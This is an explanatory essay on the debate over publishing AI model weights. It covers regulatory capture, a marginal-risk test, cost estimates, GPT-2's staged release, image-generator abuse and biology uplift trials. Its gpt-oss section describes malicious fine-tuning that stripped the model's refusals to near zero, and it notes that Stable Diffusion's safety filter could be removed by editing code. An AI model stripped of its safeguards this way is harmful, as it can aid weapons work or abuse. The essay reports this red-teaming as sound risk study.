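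Aswin Prabhakar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the same argument about real regulation. He told TechNewsWorld that big firms can absorb the cost of complying with strict rules, but new ones may not be able to. He also said that if a law makes developers responsible for how others use their tools, people may stop publishing open-source models for fear of being sued. More money doesn't solve this problem, since even Amazon can't monitor every user of a model it has given away. A law that exempts small firms could therefore still keep large ones from releasing open models.

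Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such laws attract support. When some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays, Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the two groups never had to meet. In the AI version, the Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are firms that keep their models closed and want less competition. Anthropic, as Thompson describes it, is both. Yandle's argument explains who supports a law but can't show whether the law is good, since drinking on Sundays might have done real harm.

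Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, from November 2023, replied that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and that some challengers to the big firms were also asking the government to act. It presented the critics' case fairly, comparing AI to a newly invented hammer. A government could require a licence to buy a hammer, or it could let anyone buy one and punish people who commit assault. The critics prefer the second approach because most people don't hit each other with hammers.

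That example leaves out the size of the harm, which is most of what the two sides disagree about. Police can respond to a few assaults after they happen, but that approach wouldn't work for a product that let one buyer shut down a power grid. The critics also objected to the new American rules announced that week, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Shaabana complained that only the largest companies could handle the red tape. But a computing threshold exempts developers who can't afford to reach it, at least until computing becomes cheaper.

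The charge of regulatory capture resurfaced in July 2026, when the American government was considering limits on open-weight models. Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after reporters noticed their absence. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then the only one of the three big closed developers that hadn't signed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and he described less capable open models as "a public good". But he wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including exports of advanced chips to authoritarian governments. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that made open-weight models good.

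Closed firms don't all want the same rules, or at least don't all publicly support the same ones. Critics also disagree about what purpose the talk of danger serves. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that it helps to keep regulators away and leaves large companies with more control, which is almost the opposite of what Ng and LeCun claimed. Either claim could be right about a particular company at a particular time. But if supporting regulation and opposing it are both taken as proof that a firm is self-serving, no position it takes could count in its favour.

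### Who voiced the fear

If fear of AI helps the largest technology companies, their leaders should be spreading it. In December 2024, a freelance journalist checked this for The Obsolete Newsletter by collecting what they had said about human extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but among the current heads of the biggest, only Elon Musk had explicitly said that AI threatened human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the danger overhyped. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg told an interviewer that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid.

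The warnings came mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which specialised in AI. Exceptions included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed a public statement about extinction. The journalist also cites a book by Cade Metz, which says Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, reportedly because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. So at least one head of a large company seems to have expected fear of AI to bring him unwelcome rules rather than protection.

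This is a good reply to Ng, who accused "large tech companies", but a weaker one to LeCun, who had named the heads of the three specialist laboratories. The distinction between giants and laboratories is also blurred. Google owns DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A giant can therefore gain from a laboratory's warnings while its own chief executive sounds optimistic. All these quotations are about extinction, and an executive who dismisses that risk could still exaggerate how good a new model is at hacking.

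A reader of the article made the critics' argument in the comments, saying that Altman's record fits someone who talked up the risk of extinction to win money and support for OpenAI, then played it down once ignoring safety became more profitable. The dates are consistent with this. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and a year later he left extinction out of an essay on the future of AI. The journalist largely agreed that some people may have exploited the fear, but guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015. An employee at one of the laboratories had also told the journalist that the founders were usually sincere in private about their concern.

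Altman's change of tone fits the charge that safety warnings are publicity better than the charge that they are a way to win rules against competitors. Sounding alarming may help a new company attract investors and engineers, but lobbying for such rules makes most sense once the company has a business to protect, which is when Altman became more cheerful. Amodei also sounded more hopeful in 2024, but by April 2026 Anthropic was introducing its most advanced model by describing its dangers, so the 2024 survey is a poor guide to what Anthropic has done since.

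### What each charge predicts

A firm that sincerely feared its own model and a firm acting out of self-interest would both warn people about the model and limit access to it, so neither action shows which motive a firm has. The useful evidence comes from details that the two would handle differently.

| Charge | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The firm publishes its most alarming results without failure rates, and independent tests find the model less exceptional than it claimed. | Outsiders confirm the danger, or the firm also restricts models that it hardly mentions in public. |
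| Product strategy | The firm loosens its limits when it gets more chips or a rival launches something similar, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaws. Large customers get access before defenders who can't pay. | The firm keeps its limits when it has spare chips and willing buyers, or gives defenders free access that it could have sold. |
| Regulatory capture | The firm lobbies for costs that it already bears or for duties that nobody who publishes weights could meet, and it opposes exemptions for small developers. | The firm supports rules that fall mainly on itself, or opposes binding rules altogether. |

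No single result would settle the question for every firm. Independent tests might confirm that a model is dangerous, which would weaken the charge that its developer's safety claims are publicity, but the developer could still be using the danger as an excuse to sign up large customers.

Thompson's version needs a different test, because he expects the firm to be sincere and the danger may well be real. He would predict that the firm's safety measures nearly always help its business, and that it finds reasons to drop or soften the ones that don't. Testing this requires cases where safety and profit clearly conflict, such as a firm that holds back its best model for a year even though it has spare chips, no close rival and customers waiting.

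## The case for open release unless added danger is shown

People who think open release should be the default argue that publishing a model's weights brings benefits whatever anyone's motives, so whoever wants a restriction should first show that the release would add danger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out both the benefits and a way to test for the danger. The two lead authors worked at Princeton and Stanford, but their co-authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, all of which had an interest in open models.

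### What people can do with the weights

Outsiders who have a model's weights can check its developer's claims without asking permission. They can also attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use, which Tse and colleagues consider more realistic than sending questions to a service. But weights only make scrutiny possible. Kapoor and his co-authors point out that weights don't reveal what data or labour went into a model, or what people use it for.

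Some research can't be done without open models. Scientists who study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers need to see those calculations and change them. Others need a model that stays the same, because closed developers regularly retire models and nobody can then repeat the experiment. In one project, researchers simulating how people behave online needed a model without safety filters, since real people are sometimes abusive. In another, researchers used open models to find attacks that also worked on closed ones, which helps both the developers of closed models and anyone who wants to attack those models.

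A firm could meet some of these needs by lending the weights to approved researchers, but it would then be choosing its own examiners.

Organisations with confidential data can adapt an open-weight model without sending that data to another company, as a hospital might with its patients' records. Speakers of a language with few users can improve how a model handles it when the developer had no commercial reason to do so. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb told congressional investigators closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese firm Moonshot had published.

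The last benefit is that open release spreads power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will refuse to do, but people who have a model's weights can change that. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that open models make it harder for a government to control access to information centrally. Kapoor and colleagues also worry that when too many products depend on one model, a single flaw affects all of them. They expect more variety from models that are easy to alter. This is less certain, because thousands of products can also come to depend on a few popular open-weight models. Whether open weights help newcomers compete with the largest developers depends partly on the cost of computing.

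### Prices and savings

Anyone with suitable servers can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price tends to fall towards the cost of running it. In 2025, sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five providers sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

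In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to estimate how much users would save by choosing open models, using OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, yet they handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue.

For each closed model in each week of that summer, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a standard test. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B got 75% on graduate-level science questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 67% and cost $2.00. Where they found a better and cheaper model, they calculated what customers would have paid if they had all switched to it. Total spending would have fallen between 57% and 80%, depending on the test and how they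 chose the replacement, with a median of 70.6%. They applied the median to an estimated worldwide market of $35.1 billion and got a saving of $24.8 billion a year.

Customers could have saved that money, but most didn't. Nagle and Yue also calculated that if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would pay an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This smaller range is a better guide to what a ban on open release would have cost customers directly in 2025.

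Even the larger estimate may not be waste. Customers may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as the cost of rewriting their software, the wish for a supplier they could sue, or qualities the tests missed. Much of the saving would also have been a loss to the sellers. The worldwide figure is a rough extrapolation, because OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market. But the estimates leave out models that people fine-tune or run on their own machines, and anything researchers learn from the weights. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

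Customers have since moved towards open models. Uren describes a congressional report from November 2026 which found that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter that August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The comparison with the 2025 figure of about 20% is rough, because that figure covered users everywhere, but many customers are now getting the savings that Nagle and Yue said they were missing. The report also found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

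Some of the other figures are weaker. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) cites an estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more without open source. That estimate is about ordinary software, not AI models, and Meta was describing research it had commissioned, as Nagle (2025) acknowledges in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*.

Developers don't receive most of these benefits. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to model how firms decide how open to be. They estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Firms that publish weights must therefore be hoping for later benefits, and they may stop if their plans change.

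### The marginal risk test

None of these benefits would justify publishing a model that let amateurs start a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that only repeats information about a virus from Wikipedia adds very little risk.

But public information can be hard to use. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn publicly available material into a biological weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. If he is right, measuring added danger requires comparing what people can do with the model to what they can do without it, not just checking whether its answers are already online.

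The test has six steps. Kapoor and his co-authors tried it on seven existing studies of misuse, including a 2023 paper by Hazell on spear-phishing, which means sending emails tailored to each victim to trick them into giving away money or passwords. The steps, and how Hazell's paper did on each, were:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. Hazell did this clearly. Criminals with little skill would plan the fraud and leave the writing to a language model.
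2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful frauds but didn't estimate how much harm spear-phishing was doing overall.
3. Examine the existing defences. Email services and operating systems already block many fraudulent messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Hazell said little about how well this works.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. An open model would have to help criminals get more messages past those defences, or deceive more of the people who read them. Hazell didn't analyse how criminals might use one to get past the defences.
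5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. Hazell discussed using AI to detect the messages, but not whether the existing filters needed any help.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Hazell didn't examine the assumption that existing defences would fail, or the possibility that fraudulent emails were already cheap to write.

Some invented numbers show why the fourth and fifth steps matter so much. Suppose a gang sends fraudulent emails under the following conditions:

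| How the gang writes its emails | Sent per month | Blocked | Delivered | Recipients deceived | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100,000 | 98% | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| With a closed model | 250,000 | 98% | 5,000 | 1.5% | 75 |
| With an open-weight model | 300,000 | 98% | 6,000 | 1.5% | 90 |
| With a closed model, after filters improve | 250,000 | 99.6% | 1,000 | 1.5% | 15 |
| With an open-weight model, after filters improve | 300,000 | 99.6% | 1,200 | 1.5% | 18 |

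The open-weight model adds 70 victims a month if the gang would otherwise write by hand, but only 15 if it would otherwise use a closed model and lose an occasional account. People who accept every number in the table can therefore still disagree about how dangerous the release is. If email companies improve their filters, the 15 extra victims fall to 3. But if the closed developer caught criminals often enough that the gang went back to writing by hand, the open model would add the full 70 under the old filters. An analyst therefore has to test the closed model's safeguards too, instead of assuming whether they work.

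Six of the seven studies left at least one step incomplete. One was the 2023 paper by Seger and her co-authors, which favours restricting some models. Its discussion of cyberattacks didn't compare open models with closed ones or with information on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show by itself that open models add danger.

The test can also count against open release. Kapoor and his colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable added risk, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, and the available defences were poor. In February 2024, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that better models wouldn't change the balance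 much. If those assumptions are now in doubt, the analysis needs to be redone.

Even a complete analysis wouldn't be enough to decide whether to publish a model. The test has no method for weighing the added danger against the benefits, and it covers only the kinds of harm somebody has thought of.

### From the NTIA report to 2026

The American government used much the same reasoning in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a study of open-weight models that President Biden had ordered. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and leave the models then available unrestricted, while keeping the option to restrict some later ones.

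The Trump administration has continued to favour open-weight models. In August 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the government would leave such models out of its voluntary reviews of advanced AI. In November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had a long-standing policy of "strong support" for them.

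Researchers have been more hesitant. Casper and colleagues accept that open-weight models have clear benefits, but they wrote in August 2026 that nobody knows how much risk these models will add compared with closed ones. The evidence NTIA wanted when it published its report two years earlier was still missing.

Some supporters of openness would now attach conditions to it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the large American developers the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, but only after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

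### Many small steps

A test that compares each model with the last can allow a long series of small increases in danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such increases can add up to a substantial one. If each of ten releases raised losses from fraud by 5%, no single increase would look alarming, but losses would end up 63% higher.

Developers do make this kind of comparison. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with closed models and with open ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba before publishing the weights. Once the weights were public, the next developer could include gpt-oss in its own comparison.

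One remedy is to choose a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in January 2024. Kapoor and colleagues allow analysts to use different baselines, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a stricter limit. Defences can also improve between releases, so the comparison should include them.

A fixed baseline would reveal the accumulated danger, but a single firm still wouldn't know what to do about it. If the tenth developer withheld its model, it would prevent only the last 5% increase, because the first nine models would already be out, and its users would lose all the benefits of its model. The objection therefore supports a limit shared by all developers more than it supports one firm withholding a model.

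### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and his co-authors want policymakers to consider further measures only once research has reduced the uncertainty, and only if the added risk proves significant. People who fear a catastrophe think the developer of a very powerful model should instead have to show that it is safe before publishing it, as a drug company must before selling a new medicine, because a published model can't be recalled.

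Suppose releasing a model now instead of next year is worth $1 billion to its users, but might allow someone to cause $1 trillion in damage that the delay would prevent. Releasing it now is the better choice only if the probability of that damage is below one in a thousand. Tests can show whether a model helps amateurs with a laboratory task, but they can hardly distinguish a risk of one in 500 from a risk of one in 5,000. When the evidence is that poor, the decision will go against whichever side has the burden of proof.

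Supporters of openness can reply that nobody can test every possible use of a model, so requiring proof of safety could keep any model private forever. The requirement would also rule out many closed models, since people get around their safeguards too. Expensive tests could also protect large firms from competitors, which critics say is what those firms want.

The best answer to these replies is to ask developers for specific tests instead of proof, and for more tests as models become more capable. Tse and colleagues recommend roughly this. A model well below the best closed models would need only a simple evaluation. One that matched them would need standard tests, and one that exceeded them would need the most thorough testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release. Developers would have to test both the model as published and what a capable team could make it do.

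That seems fairer than putting the whole burden of proof on either side. A model well behind the leading ones resembles many that people have already used for months or years. Its developer can therefore cite their record, and a critic who expects the model to be unusually dangerous should explain why.

### The first model of its kind

The first model with a new ability has no such record. NTIA said in 2024 that evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous ability existed. By then, if the weights were public, a restriction would be too late.

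Analysts can compare a new model with people and older tools. If the model finds software flaws, they can measure how many a skilled programmer finds in the same time, how much the programmer charges, and how many more an amateur finds with the model's help. These comparisons give some idea of the added danger, though they won't reveal uses that nobody has thought of.

When a closed model reaches the new ability first, its developer can also watch how customers try to misuse it. Tse and colleagues suggest using records of these attempts to anticipate how people will misuse similar open-weight models. Open release by default is therefore easier to defend when a closed model had the ability first. But this defense depends on another firm having restricted access and shared what it saw. If an open-weight model is the first to reach a dangerous ability, the only evidence will be what its developer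 and outside testers collected before release.

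## What earlier releases and tests showed about harm

Developers have predicted harm from new models since at least 2019, so some of the predictions are now old enough to check. That year, OpenAI feared that its language model GPT-2 would help people fill the internet with fake text. In 2022, it worried that image generators would help users fake pictures of real people, and it limited its own generator while another company published one. Waiting to see whether models help people make biological weapons would be too dangerous, so researchers have relied on tests to study that risk.

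### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote something reasonable about half the time. It could also repeat itself, change the subject for no reason or describe fires burning under water.

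OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use language models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse or fakery, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published a version less than a tenth of the full size and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model, whose release Synced (2019) reported on 5 November.

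| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Readers' credibility score for its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Older accounts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, which were OpenAI's first figures.

Within a day, people were accusing OpenAI of seeking publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that most academic language researchers had reacted badly, saying the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. OpenAI probably made the reaction worse by letting a few news outlets try a demonstration version (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*) while most researchers had only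 the small model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI's announcement was more hesitant than the headlines. The company wrote that it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who did so at first and to gain time for a discussion.

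### What OpenAI learned in nine months

OpenAI used the time between releases of GPT-2 to study the model with four research organisations. Among other things, they examined whether people would believe its text and whether software could detect it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the project.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers would believe news articles generated with GPT-2. They had a person generate the articles and choose which ones to show, because a real propaganda office would probably do the same. In one group of readers, 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said in August that results like these made it more cautious.

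Cornell's later survey scored the models by size (scores in the table above). The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the one already public, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. But it scored 0.84 points higher than the model released in May, so small gains between releases had again added up.

Neither study measured harm. A reader can find an article credible and soon forget it, and someone spreading propaganda still has to get it in front of people. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies came a little closer to studying actual misuse. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, and the model could then produce propaganda for each. This established that extremists could use GPT-2, but not that they would choose to.

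OpenAI trained a classifier to tell the full model's text from ordinary web pages, and it detected about 95% of the model's text. But OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine. A detector that catches 95% of the machine's posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 9,500 posts correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so people will have written about five in six of the flagged posts. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of post, it would flag 9,990 correctly and 990 wrongly, and people would have written about one in eleven.

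OpenAI published its detector anyway, while admitting that this would help some people learn to evade it.

### The students' copy

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. Two master's students at Brown University then published one before OpenAI released its own. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had previous experience in language modelling. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI hadn't published its training data, so they built a similar dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. They tried several times to get details from OpenAI's researchers, without success. Their model still scored about as well as the original on most of the tests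 they tried.

The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google supplied it. The students argued that if two beginners could do this, many others could too. They also argued that defenders needed such models because the best tools for spotting generated text were themselves text generators.

So after six months, anyone with $50,000 and some patience could get around OpenAI's restriction. That requirement might stop a teenager or a small-time spammer but not a government. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has since reported training a model of GPT-2's standard in about three hours for $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

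When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It added that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The finding is weaker than people often make it sound, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the preceding nine months, so it can't show how criminals would use the full model.

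### False alarm or rehearsal

OpenAI later played down the danger of GPT-2. According to Nolan, it cited the model in a 2025 safety post as a case of treating a system with "outsized caution relative to its apparent power", and linked this caution to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap.

Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected strongly. He said the staged release had nothing to do with a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, the approach the company now says it believes in. Many security experts had thanked it at the time. He suspected the new version of the story was setting up a burden of proof under which the company would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

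Both sides accept that GPT-2 did little visible damage. They disagree about whether the caution was sensible given what OpenAI knew in February 2019, and on that point Brundage has the better argument. The restriction did little to hinder researchers, who could use the smaller versions and mostly had to wait less than a year for the full one. The announcement had also called the decision an experiment and predicted that such concerns would grow, so the rehearsal argument wasn't invented after the alarm proved false. Three of the announcement's seven signatories, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic, which withheld a much more capable model seven years after the announcement.

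However, defenders of the rehearsal tend to leave out that it made later warnings less convincing. People who remember GPT-2 as the model that was too dangerous to release are harder to persuade the next time a company gives such a warning. A company can practise its procedures on a harmless model without telling the public that the model might be dangerous, and it loses some credibility if it does tell them.

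Clark seems to have reached a mixed view. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back on "wild-eyed technologists" making very confident claims. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) picks out Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be ruined by getting the date wrong. Clark thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policies today, especially since governments rarely give powers back. But he stood by the 2019 recommendation that governments should monitor AI's abilities and effects more systematically.

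His point about timing fits GPT-2 well. OpenAI had named plausible misuses of a machine that writes fluently, but GPT-2 wasn't fluent enough to be worth using for them. The company gave a similar explanation in November, saying that misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent.

### The image generators of 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. It removed explicit images from the training data, tried to block requests for sexual pictures and pictures of public figures, and admitted people gradually from a waiting list until September. Stability AI published the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, that August. The software came with a filter for sexual images, but anyone could switch it off by changing a few lines of code.

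In November, Stability AI released a second version trained on far fewer sexual images. Many users disliked the change and kept using the first version, which they already had.

People had been faking sexual pictures of celebrities for years, but a convincing fake took skill or special software. Someone with Stable Diffusion, a good home computer and about twenty photographs of a person could fine-tune the model to draw that person in any situation. In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times.

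The figures on children come mainly from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and gets them removed. It confirmed 51 reports of AI-generated material in 2023 and 245 in 2024. A report usually concerns one web page, which may hold many images. AI-generated videos came later and rose much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, and IWF analysts put about two-thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. The counts don't cover everything that exists, and they depend partly on where and how hard analysts look, but better searching is unlikely to explain a more than 260-fold rise in one year.

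We can't tell from the IWF's totals how much of this is due to open weights, because a count of images doesn't show which models made them. Two other kinds of evidence suggest that a lot of it is. When the IWF studied an offenders' forum in 2023, it found people using openly available software, which let them make unlimited images on their own machines with no company watching. The models that Hawkins and colleagues counted could exist only because somebody had published the original weights. This evidence is consistent with the considerable added risk that Kapoor and colleagues found.

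Keeping the weights private isn't enough to prevent the same harm, though. In January 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot that xAI runs on its own servers, asked it to undress people in photographs, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. xAI could have blocked these requests from the start but chose not to. It restricted the feature after governments protested, whereas Stability AI can't restrict copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers.

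It is harder to say what would have happened if Stability AI had not released its model weights. Another group would probably have published a similar model before long. A delay would still have spared some victims, and schools, police and legislators might have used the time to prepare if they had believed the warning.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

By 2025, OpenAI was preparing to publish weights again, for gpt-oss. Developers of open models usually reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests, but that rate is weak evidence of how a copy will behave after someone has trained it to stop refusing.

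OpenAI's staff therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before anyone else had it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this *malicious fine-tuning*. The team imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain a finished model but couldn't build one from scratch. They took three steps:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable in general.
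2. They trained one version on biology, using questions from specialists and a web browser.
3. They trained another version on hacking contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

The retrained biology version improved a great deal on some tests. One required long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. Human experts scored about 20%, the normal model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the biology version beat the experts. The normal model's zero therefore reflected its refusal to answer and gave OpenAI almost no evidence of what it knew. The biology version still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that task.

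OpenAI then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

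Training for hacking achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, every model failed every time unless it had hints. Most of the failures had little to do with security. For example, the model stopped too early or wrongly estimated how long a program would take to run. These scores date from mid-2025 and don't show what 2026 models can do.

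OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the tests that even the retrained model had not reached the "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI published the weights that August.

OpenAI was testing its own model, which by then it presumably wanted to release. But it attacked the model harder than most outsiders could have. It didn't retrain the competing open models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them and, against its own interest, overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. The tests could also have understated the danger, because the team had fairly little training data and gave the model only simple tools. A patient attacker might get more out of it.

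The larger problem is that nearly all the biology tests consisted of questions. Making a virus requires handling live cells, and it isn't clear how much a good answer helps with that.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI models help novices in biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without any AI tools. The other 77 had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

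The participants' tasks imitated the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that doctors use in gene therapy. For each task, they were given a goal but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The researchers had decided in advance to count how many people completed all three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

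This null result isn't good evidence that AI made no difference, because with so few successes, luck could easily hide a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI divided by the rate with the internet alone ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If seven in a hundred novices succeed with the internet alone, the data are compatible with anything from about two to about eighteen in a hundred succeeding with AI.

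The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of specialists and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit:

- In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was clearer (79.7% and 62.5%).
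- The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- The team divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- When the team pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, it estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The pooled estimate should be treated with some caution because the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It is still probably the best single estimate from the trial.

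The chat records help explain why the models' excellent test scores didn't lead to novices making more viruses. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a specialist might have noticed. The novices using AI ordered their materials sooner than the internet group did, but chose the right ones no more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Over the weeks, the AI group became less confident in AI, while the internet group became more confident that it would have helped them.

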